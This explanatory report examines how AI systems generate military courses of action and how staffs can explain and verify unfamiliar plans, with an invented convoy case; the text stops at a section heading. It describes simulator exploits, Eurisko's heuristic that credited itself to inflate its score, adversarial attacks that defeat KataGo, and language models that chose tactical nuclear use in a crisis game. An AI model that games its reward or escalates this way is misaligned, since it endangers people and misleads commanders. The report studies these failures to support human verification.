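# Explaining and Verifying Unfamiliar AI-Generated Military Plans

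## How AI systems propose military plans, and the problem of a plan no one recognises

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission into orders. Officers have long done this by hand, with maps, written estimates and much debate. Armed forces, especially those of the United States, are now adding AI decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to the person who makes the decision. Some of these systems draft a whole course of action, the military term for one complete option for carrying out a mission, including who does what, where, when and why. They can produce in seconds a draft that used to take a staff hours or days.

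If the draft resembles what the staff would have written, the main change is speed. The harder case is an unfamiliar plan, one that competent staff would not have produced and cannot judge from training or experience. Such a plan may be better than anything the staff had thought of, or it may be a blunder of a kind that people do not make and therefore do not look for. The staff must still tell the commander whether to adopt it. To do that, they need an explanation of why the system produced the plan and verification, which is a check that the plan meets its stated requirements. A verified plan can still fail if the requirements or the model behind the plan do not match the real situation. Checking for such a mismatch is called validation.

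### How a headquarters plans by hand

The US Army's planning method is called the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply creative thinking and doctrine, the armed forces' agreed written methods, to a problem. He says staffs master it only with time and training. An older Army handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, has a chapter for each step, starting with the receipt of the mission.

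Mission analysis follows. The staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, what forces, time and supplies it has, and which limits it may not break. It also studies the enemy. The South Korean paper *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides that study into evaluating the battle area, analysing it, assessing what the enemy can do and predicting what it will do. The prediction is important because, as the paper points out, a manoeuvre plan that assumes the wrong enemy plan may miss its objective and put the troops at greater risk.

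The staff then develops several courses of action, which must differ in more than detail, and war-games each one. One officer plays the friendly force and another plays the enemy, and they work through each move, the enemy's reaction and the response to that reaction. They mainly look for points where the plan would fail, such as a bridge that two units need at the same hour or a reserve that arrives too late. The staff fixes what it can, compares the remaining options on factors such as risk, speed and cost, and recommends one. The commander makes the choice, and may also combine two options or ask the staff to do more work.

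All this takes a lot of people because, as *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains, no commander alone can absorb the changing intelligence, the state of the friendly forces, the terrain and the supply situation. Each staff section therefore tracks part of this information in a running estimate and turns it into a judgement the commander can use.

As a by-product of the planning process, the officers who recommend an option to the commander understand it, because they have drafted it, tested it and fixed its weaknesses. If the commander asks why the reserve sits behind the second ridge, the officer who put it there can explain. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the experience, expertise and judgement of the commander and staff among the inputs to the first step. When a machine generates the plan, there may be no one who knows why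 it was designed that way.

### Plans from search and reinforcement learning

AI systems make plans in two main ways. In one, a program uses a simulator, or at least a model of the situation, to search for actions that score well.

A classical planning program has a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it has. It tries sequences of actions, discards those that break a limit and returns the best-scoring sequence it finds. Many such programs are deterministic, so the same inputs give the same plan, and a patient person can retrace the program's steps.

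Reinforcement learning relies on practice instead. An agent, here a program that gives orders to simulated units, starts with more or less arbitrary choices, plays an engagement through and receives a score. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that choices which led to high scores become more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. What comes out is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward,

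$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an engagement that lasts $T$ steps.

Everything then depends on what earns reward. Two US Army researchers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, give the scoring for a river-crossing battle, Operation TigerClaw, which runs inside a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The score amounts to

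$$R = 10\,(C + E - B - F),$$

where $C$ counts friendly units that advance over a bridge, $E$ enemy units out of action, $B$ retreats back over a bridge and $F$ friendly units lost. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit comes to exactly zero. The sum has no term for doctrine, none for fuel, and none for whether an officer would recognise the plan.

An agent trained to maximise a score can depart from human practice. A military staff starts from what has worked for other staffs, but training pushes the agent towards any move that earns more points, even one that no instructor would teach. The best-known example is a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that Go masters first took for a mistake. Sometimes, however, an odd move scores well only because of an error or gap in the simulation. Training reinforces such moves, known as simulator exploits, just as strongly.

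How far an agent strays from familiar plans depends partly on where its developers start it. One of the learning agents that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison started from a single human demonstration, around which its developers had built a series of increasingly difficult exercises. It still needed 112,000 simulated battles, or about 70 million time steps across 35 parallel workers. It was also trained for one set of forces on one piece of terrain, and would adapt poorly to others without more training.

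Vendors now offer methods of this kind to headquarters. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that US Special Operations Command would prototype Omega, a planner from a Texas start-up, under an agreement worth up to $7.5 million. The company's founder, Andy Markoff, says Omega generates objectives, the tactics to achieve them and the tasks behind those tactics as one linked plan, and can repair that plan in seconds as the fight changes. He describes a suite of small specialised models that use methods ranging from classical planning to deep reinforcement learning, with general language models limited to a narrow role. These are the vendor's own claims, and they come with no test results.

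### Plans from language models

The other main method uses a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The model receives a written description of the mission and writes a plan. COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich built at the Army Research Laboratory, is a useful example because they published the whole pipeline, including the wording of the prompt.

The prompt opens with standing instructions that describe the model as an assistant to military commanders. They require it to give every friendly unit one of only two orders: move to a point and attack whatever is in the way, or go and engage a particular enemy unit. The prompt then provides very little doctrine, just a few sentences naming six forms of manoeuvre (including envelopment and infiltration), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.

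For the TigerClaw mission, the researchers then supplied the objective in plain English, the names and coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and position. One variant also received an image of the map with the forces drawn on it.

The model's reply follows a fixed template, with a name for the plan, an overview of the strategy and an order for each unit. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible with the time, space and resources available, why its advantages justify its losses, why it suits the mission, and how it differs from the other options. Military staffs apply the same tests to their own plans. Ordinary software then turns the reply into a map with arrows for a person to look at.

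That person picks an option and types corrections. To keep the experiment fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to assign only the scout unit to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. The model rewrote the plan after each correction. After the human approved the final version, the system ran it repeatedly in the simulator and reported the results. A first draft took seconds, and a final plan took a few minutes, including the human's time.

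When the model writes that its plan is feasible, it does so in the same reply as the plan, without calculating distance or fuel. In this pipeline, the simulator runs only after approval, so the overview cannot establish that a plan is viable, meaning that it can be carried out with the forces, fuel, time and information available. A viable plan is not necessarily the best one, or a wise one. A later designer could run the simulator earlier, and some newer systems do combine language models with simulation.

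Much less is known about whether language models depart from human practice as game-playing agents can. Their plans might be expected to be conventional, because the models learn from what people have written, the prompt contains doctrine, and a human corrects the draft. But the demand for distinguishable options rewards difference for its own sake, and developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so the two ways of making plans are less separate than they were. Goecks and Waytowich used 2023 versions of GPT-4, which later models have long since surpassed, so the resulting plans may be a poor guide to what a current model would propose. Systems in service are also unlikely to provide much evidence. Park and colleagues complain that secrecy makes the maturity of military planners hard to assess, and that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce.

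### What is in use in late 2026

Public announcements tend not to distinguish target recommendations from whole plans, though the two pose quite different problems. A target recommendation covers a narrow decision, such as which of the available aircraft should strike a particular radar. A whole plan ties together many decisions over hours or days, and has to work against an enemy who reacts to them. The systems with the most users mainly produce target recommendations.

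The main one among them is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is in every US combatant command. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images and other feeds onto one map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets. A user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering anything. US forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a report of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's statement that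 the number doubles every six months.

An officer who doubts a ranking of this kind can check the fuel and distance figures for the aircraft at the top. The recommendation is small enough to check this way, though the check does not show that the strike is lawful or wise. Palantir also lists deliberate planning, which produces whole plans, among Maven's capabilities, and a former Maven technology chief has said that language models help analysts develop courses of action. The language model used in Maven has been changing. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the company and the Pentagon clashed over limits on its use, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the replacement was nearly complete. Staff who have learned how one model tends to behave may therefore find themselves using a different one through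 the same interface.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is harder to classify. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. Most of the announcement concerns targeting, and it does not specify how much of a plan an "option" contains. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was in charge of the network. In November it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, with no change of mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

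Thunderforge comes closer to producing whole plans. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) described a contract for Scale AI to combine language models, simulations and war games between software agents. The agents would refine proposed courses of action as well as test them, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. An early use of Thunderforge was in May 2025 at Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, a senior official of the Pacific command said that the staff was using a language model to assess courses of action, and called it a stepping stone to something larger.

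*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that Thunderforge was in use across the Pacific and European commands by October 2026. It also reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups, in tests by a defence research organisation it does not name. The same figure heads an advertisement for *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an e-book by Thunderforge's builder, Scale AI. Even if the figure is accurate, it concerns mission analysis, which comes before any course of action exists, so it is not evidence about the quality of the plans that follow.

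COA-GPT is still experimental. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT's part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July. Leaders could show the software what they intended by drawing on a shared map, which the laboratory hopes will reduce misunderstandings between people and machines. Researchers can replace components, including the AI, without rebuilding the rest of the system.

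AI planning is likely to spread to more routine work than targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined two candidates, resupplying artillery with ammunition and the 72-hour cycle in which air staffs plan each day's sorties. The main obstacle in both was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. An AI planner without that data lacks facts that an officer may know by heart, and some of its plans will seem strange for that reason.

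### The dilemma in "Alien Oracles"

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) considers what a commander should do with a plan that looks wrong but may be brilliant. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put many commanders in this position, which they compare to William Tecumseh Sherman's in the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to take Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory, away from his own supply lines, and attacking the city from the rear. The orthodoxy of the day called for secure supplies, a safe base and concentrated forces. Sherman, a very able general, expected disaster, but he obeyed and the city fell.

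Their argument rests on three claims. First, they claim that advanced AI will have what they call strategic acuity in some complex domains, meaning far better judgement than any human's, because it finds faint patterns in masses of data and can explore without human examples. They point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Second, they claim that the more original a machine's plan is, the less a commander will understand of it at first sight. Third, they argue that no explanation a human can follow in the time a war allows will convey the real rationale of the most creative plans. A system can still produce a plausible story, which they compare to what parents tell children about Santa Claus, and a commander may be unable to tell it from a faithful explanation, one that names what really led the system to its output.

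This creates a dilemma for commanders, who can either act on a plan they do not understand or refuse it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such plans. Stopping to question the AI system also takes time. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and lost time. They propose having independently built systems check one another.

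The claim about acuity is more a forecast than a finding. Its examples are games, which have fixed rules and millions of complete contests with undisputed results for a program to learn from. No headquarters has either for a real war. The claim about creativity may well be true, but a baffling plan is not necessarily a creative one, because bad plans are often baffling too. People remember AlphaGo's strange move because AlphaGo won. It would be a basic mistake for a commander to treat strangeness as a sign of genius, and Hill and Blair do not recommend doing so.

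Vicksburg is also an imperfect parallel, because Sherman understood Grant's plan and could say exactly what he feared about it. He had also watched Grant's judgement for some time, and Hill and Blair themselves write that he "knew and trusted his superior". A staff using a new planning system has no such history with it.

How strong the dilemma is depends on a quantity that nobody in the argument supplies. Let $p$ be the share of a system's unfamiliar plans that really are better than the staff's own, $G$ the average gain from following one of those, and $L$ the average loss from following one of the others. Following them all beats refusing them all only if

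$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a bad plan does three times as much harm as a good one does good, more than 75% of the strange plans must be good for using them to be worthwhile on average. Claiming that a system has strategic acuity means claiming that this share, $p$, is high. There are so few public evaluations of complete planners that a commander has little evidence for estimating $p$ independently.

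Still, these objections do not remove the problem. If even a minority of the unfamiliar plans are better, a headquarters that rejects them all will lose the better ones, and people will die as a result. The inequality compares two blanket policies. A staff that has some time can do better than either if it has a way to tell the better unfamiliar plans from the worse ones.

### A relief convoy

In an invented example, an enemy force has cut off a garrison, and sixty trucks must reach it within 36 hours. Each truck has a range of 400 km and must return. The staff expects to use the direct road, but its AI planner proposes a different plan.

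| | The plan the staff expects | The plan the AI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Direct road, 120 km | Northern road, 210 km |
| Main feature | One bridge on the way | Night march at 15 km/h |
| Escort | No feint | Half of it feints at the bridge |
| Chance of success in the planner's model | 70% | 88% |

A feint is a sham attack that draws the enemy's attention, in this case to a bridge the trucks will not cross. No one on the staff would have drawn up this plan, in which the convoy takes the longer road slowly, at night, with half of its protection sent away.

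The only evidence for the plan so far is the planner's own estimate that it has an 88% chance of success. If the planner's model is right, taking the direct road out of habit would raise the chance of failure from 12% to 30%. But the same system produced both the plan and the estimate, so any mistake in its assumptions about the enemy or the northern road could have led to both. The commander wants a recommendation, and the 36 hours have started.

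## Finding out why the plan is unfamiliar

The convoy staff should first ask what could have made the plan so strange. There are five main possibilities, and each calls for a different check. If the staff skips this step, it may spend hours on a check that cannot find the fault.

The planner may have discovered something the staff missed, perhaps that the enemy watches the direct road closely but sees little of the northern one at night. But it may also lack a fact that any local driver knows, such as a culvert being too weak for loaded trucks. Its simulation may wrongly make slow vehicles harder to spot, in which case the night march is a simulator exploit. If its score counts only the trucks that arrive, it leaves out the commander's other goal of getting the escort back alive. Or the enemy may have planted a report that the northern road is empty. The staff would receive the same plan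 with the same 88% in all five cases.

| Possible cause | What points to it | Which check would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Real discovery | An advantage that officers can name once they have seen it, and that does not hang on one assumption | Play against an opponent who knows the plan; a second planner built independently |
| Missing fact or constraint | A step that drivers, engineers or lawyers at once call impossible or unlawful | Comparison with maps, fuel figures, orders and the law |
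| Simulator exploit | A high score that depends on one narrow feature of the simulation | Small changes to the simulation, or a different simulation |
| Goal that differs from the commander's | Success on the stated objective at a price the commander would not pay | Questions about what the plan trades away, and why it scored above the expected one |
| Corrupted or planted data | Heavy reliance on one report, or on enemy positions that look arranged | Tracing the report to its source, and planning again without it |

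These signs are only hints, and a plan can be unfamiliar for several reasons at once. A real discovery is the hardest to recognise directly, because people can think of a reason why almost any plan is good once they have seen it. A staff usually concludes that a plan is a real discovery by ruling out the other explanations.

### AlphaGo's strange moves, good and bad

In one week of March 2016, AlphaGo played a brilliant, strange move and several bad ones while beating Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Go masters first took the brilliant move, move 37 of the second game, for a mistake. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played and helped the program win the game.

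Winning the game does not prove that the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won anyway. Better evidence came from KataGo, a Go program that other developers built later. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo analyzes the position and plays the same move after one other exchange of stones.

Two games later, Lee played a surprising move, number 78, to which Google DeepMind also assigns odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79. According to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, the program's value network, which estimates who will win, still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87 (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo later resigned.

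Some of its later moves in that game looked bizarre, and after three straight wins an onlooker might well have suspected a hidden plan. There was none, according to the Go programmer Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*. He picks out moves 87 and 161 as threats that an opponent can easily refute, and explains them by the way the program searched. AlphaGo sampled many possible continuations and averaged the results. In some of those continuations the opponent ignored the threat, which raised the average. Let $W$ be the chance of winning if the opponent ignores the threat, $L$ the chance if the opponent answers it, and $q$ the share of sampled continuations in which the opponent ignores it. The search values the threat at

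$$V = qW + (1-q)L.$$

With invented figures of $W = 90\%$, $L = 5\%$ and $q = 10\%$, the value is 13.5%, so the threat scores higher than a solid move worth 10%. But a competent opponent will always answer the threat, so it is really worth 5%. Kierulf proposes scoring such a move by the opponent's best reply instead of the average one. He was reasoning from outside DeepMind, but the mechanism he describes fits the moves.

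The convoy plan also includes a threat, the feint at the bridge, which helps only if the enemy reacts to it. If the planner reached 88% by averaging over many simulated enemies, some of which fall for the feint, the figure is too high for the same reason as AlphaGo's. The staff should ask for the plan's chance of success when the enemy ignores the feint.

Neither the rarity of a move nor the program's confidence in it distinguished AlphaGo's good moves from its bad ones. Even a real discovery may be useless to people who cannot carry it out. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* mentions Libratus, a poker program that beat champions with betting patterns that professionals had long advised against. Human players later tried to copy these patterns and often failed. A military plan that relies on a machine's memory and precision may likewise fail when tired drivers have to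 carry it out at night.

### Winning by the rules as written

Traveller is a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won the 1981 championship with a fleet designed with his program Eurisko. Lenat had never played the game. He gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 of the game's concepts, such as acceleration and armour, and the program ran about 10,000 simulated battles, adjusting its designs and its rules of thumb after each one. Lenat read the results every morning and removed mistakes. He attributed 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

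Most contestants brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20, leaving it with 46 ships against one. It also held in reserve a tiny unarmed vessel that practically nothing could hit. The program got this idea from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round.

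In the tournament, this was a discovery rather than an exploit, because only the rules determined who won. The people who ran such tournaments were less happy with those rules. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted fixes for missiles that weighed nothing, ships that were statistically impossible to hit, and designers who bought single batteries of many weapons just to benefit from a quirk in the damage rules. If a navy had used the 1981 rules to prepare for a real battle, a fleet built on such features would have been a simulator exploit. Telling a discovery from an exploit therefore requires validating the simulator, and a staff cannot do it by studying the plan alone.

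The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the event. Eurisko won again, because some of its rules of thumb were general enough to carry over. That counts against the idea that it had merely found one loophole, though the new rules may also have had loopholes. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

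Eurisko also produced a much plainer exploit. The program scored each of its rules of thumb for usefulness, and Lenat noticed one whose score kept climbing. That rule did nothing useful and simply found the highest-scoring concepts and entered its own name as their creator. The rising score exposed the exploit because results had not improved with it, and a military staff can look for the same pattern.

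An air-combat contest in 2020 is closer to the problem a real headquarters faces. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that a program from the small company Heron Systems beat seven rival programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, all in simulation. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Rules for training fights normally forbid pilots to attack head-on or to come within 500 feet of each other.

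A staff faced with such a tactic has to ask what the rule is for. The 500-foot limit prevents accidents in training, a reason that matters much less in war. It also keeps a pilot from flying through the debris of an aircraft he has just destroyed, which is just as dangerous in combat. Aviation Today (2020) reported an Air Force weapons school graduate's warning that the program had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which no pilot ever has. A head-on pass at 100 feet is much riskier if the other aircraft's position is slightly uncertain. So the tactic succeeded partly because of superb aim, partly because the contest left out the 500-foot limit, and partly because the simulation provided perfect information.

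The follow-up shows that developers can train an AI to respect a constraint it previously lacked. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a programme update on the X-62A, a modified F-16, whose team trained and tested AI agents to comply with combat training rules and avoid collisions. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a human pilot in a real jet, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the AI broke none of the training rules.

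### Blunders that an opponent can provoke

An enemy can get a headquarters to adopt a bad plan without breaking into its computers. The evidence again comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program played poorly by normal standards, but it won by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers learned the method and beat various superhuman programs without a computer's help.

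*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The original attack had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

KataGo's own developer had already tried the first defence, which was to add examples of the ring attack to the program's training. This stopped the original attacker completely. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, its win rate recovered from zero to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. A newer attacker won 56% of its games against a still stronger version from May 2024, which searched very deeply before each move. Another attacker found a different weakness, setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of its games when KataGo searched less deeply.

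For the second defence, the researchers trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker that needed less than 5% as much training as the defender won 81% of games at moderate search depth. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that as well. Deeper search and more training made the attacks harder but did not stop them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against its equals never encounters certain odd positions.

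These attackers never altered KataGo's data and made only legal moves on an open board. An army can do much the same by parking vehicles where the other side's drones will photograph them. The parallel is limited because the researchers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. An enemy would seldom have that kind of access to a secret planner, though it might have it to a public model on which the planner was built.

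Even amateur players can learn to see the danger in a ring of stones, so an officer who thinks that a plan gives the enemy an advantage and gains nothing in return may be right, however strong the planner's record. Agreement between two planners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both may share a weakness. Several Go programs shared the ring weakness, so KataGo's favourable evaluation of move 37 would have been weaker evidence if the position had contained a ring.

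### Goals the commander does not share

When a system has a reward formula, staff can at least read what it was built to maximise. A language model has no such formula to read, and its leanings show only in its choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

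Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the options were concessions to the opponent, ranging from minimal ones to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

All-out nuclear war was rarer than those figures might suggest. The game included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had escalated a lesser, though already extreme, choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never did.

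GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out war. Payne notes that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios.

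This may mean that the models have goals a commander would reject, but the design of the game could also explain it. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the game always produced a winner, and a player who wants to win has little reason to concede. No humans played it for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. All three of Payne's models have since been superseded, so his percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A staff should test whether its own model is similarly sensitive to wording.

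The convoy's planner has a deadline of 36 hours. The staff can run it again with 48 hours, or tell it that half the supplies would keep the garrison going for two days. If the feint disappears, the deadline was the reason the plan put the escort at risk, and the commander may be able to get it extended. A planner that never proposes a delay or a partial delivery, whatever the staff tells it, may not be evaluating those options at all. Developers can test for such tendencies before a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark that compares language models on measures including how often they attack civilian and dual-use targets in simulated conflicts.

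### Whether a language model can go beyond precedent

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) argues that generative AI can predict from past observations but cannot reason abductively, meaning it cannot draw inferences about a problem that has no precedent. (Philosophers usually use the word for inferring the best explanation of the evidence.) The paper says that command in war demands such reasoning, and that models trained on existing knowledge will by design hold back novel recommendations. This comes close to saying that language models can only repeat what people have already written. If that is true, a strange plan from a language model cannot be a discovery, and the staff can cross out the first row of the table.

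Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence comes from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists in training used Donovan, a Scale AI system, to help work out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario, the students' proposals, nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the system could not supply a consideration that nobody had given it.

This is weak support for such a broad claim, and they call their evidence anecdotal. Taiwan has plenty of precedent in discussions of China, since a model's training data must contain an enormous amount about it. Donovan failed to bring up something familiar, which is a real fault in a planning aid but different from the one they claim. The human students missed it too. Boyce (2026) reports support from another method, a pilot at the Army War College that included an oral exam in which faculty asked impromptu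 follow-up questions. Such an exam comes closer to testing abductive reasoning than a fixed test does. But the pilot also led Boyce to ask what military exams measure if AI can pass them.

Results in mathematics have since contradicted the general claim. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A month later the company released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) counts that conjecture among the two big open problems in optimization. Nobody had written down either answer for a model to copy. The proofs may recombine known methods, but a military plan can be new in that way too. Eurisko's fleet, for example, used parts available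 to every other player.

It is unclear how far this applies to war. A conjecture has an exact statement, and no enemy is trying to make the proof fail. More importantly, a program called Lean can check a formal proof step by step, so a model can fail a thousand times with little harm and people see only the attempt that worked. A headquarters has no equivalent program to reject bad plans before it sees them. One expert quoted by Breaking Defense said that an AI could print a proof that its plan was the best available, assuming its information was correct, but that no human could read through it all. A proof checker could now check such a proof, but it could not establish that the information was correct, which is usually the main source of doubt in war.

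Wilcox and Metcalf are more convincing when they point out that practice in simulation depends on the data behind the simulation, so a model can learn the wrong lessons from a bad simulation. The mathematical results therefore show that an AI system can find what experts have missed, but they don't show how often an unfamiliar military plan is such a find.

### How often a plan that passes review is good

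Suppose, using invented figures, that one unfamiliar plan in five is better than the staff's own, and that the staff has a decent review process, which passes 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. Most people who have just watched a plan pass would be surprised to learn that it has only about a 43% chance of being better than the staff's own.

Out of 100 unfamiliar plans, 20 are good and 80 are bad. The review passes 18 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones, 42 in all. The chance that a plan is good, given that it has passed, is

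$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 43\%.$$

The plan is still probably worse than the staff's own. The review helped, since it raised the chance that the plan is better from 20% to 43%, and only two of the 58 plans it rejected were good. But the staff needs a chance of 75% if a bad plan does three times as much harm as a good one does good.

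Passing more of the good plans would barely help. If the staff passed all of them and still passed 30% of the bad ones, only 45% of the plans that passed would be good. The staff has to catch more of the bad plans. To reach 75% while still passing 18 good plans, it could pass no more than six of the 80 bad ones, or 7.5%.

It could also add a second review. If the second review had the same pass rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a plan that passed both would be good about 69% of the time. With a third such review, the figure would be about 87%. Independence is hard to achieve, and it depends on the causes in the table. A fuel calculation will catch a missing constraint but not a planted report. Two reviews that rely on the same faulty simulation will tend to pass the same exploits, and if they always agree, a plan that passes both is still good 43% of the time, the same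 as after one review.

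## Checking the plan against facts, limits and law

A staff can check a good deal about a plan without knowing why the planner chose it, such as whether a truck can drive 420 km on one tank of fuel. These checks are quick and need no explanation from the AI, so they should come first. However, they mostly rule plans out, and a plan that passes them all may still be worse than taking the direct road.

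### The five tests that staffs already use

US Army doctrine gives staffs five tests for screening a course of action before they compare it with others. The same tests apply to AI-generated plans.

| Test | What it asks | The AI's convoy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does it accomplish the mission within the commander's intent? | Probably, if the commander accepts a weaker escort |
| Feasible | Do time, space and resources allow it? | Time yes, fuel no |
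| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and risk? | Only the commander can decide |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other options? | Yes |
| Complete | Does it cover who does what, where, when and how, to the end? | Not yet: it has no refuelling for the return |

Feasibility and most of completeness depend on facts that a clerk or a program can check. Suitability and acceptability depend on what the commander wants and will risk. The distinguishability test keeps a staff from offering one serious option and two that are not meant to be chosen, and an unfamiliar plan passes it almost by definition. The staff should run the tests itself, even if a language model's output includes an argument that its plan passes, as COA-GPT's output does.

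A checking program can also reject a good plan. Officers learn many rules in training, and whoever writes the program's limits will be tempted to include them all. A program built on the accepted military rules of 1863 would have rejected Grant's march on Vicksburg. The staff should therefore ask where each limit comes from, and let a plan be ruled out by physics, the law or a standing order, but not by habit alone. For example, convoy commanders dislike splitting an escort because half an escort may not beat off an ambush. The staff can work out how large an ambush the remaining half could handle on the northern road.

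### Stepping through the plan one action at a time

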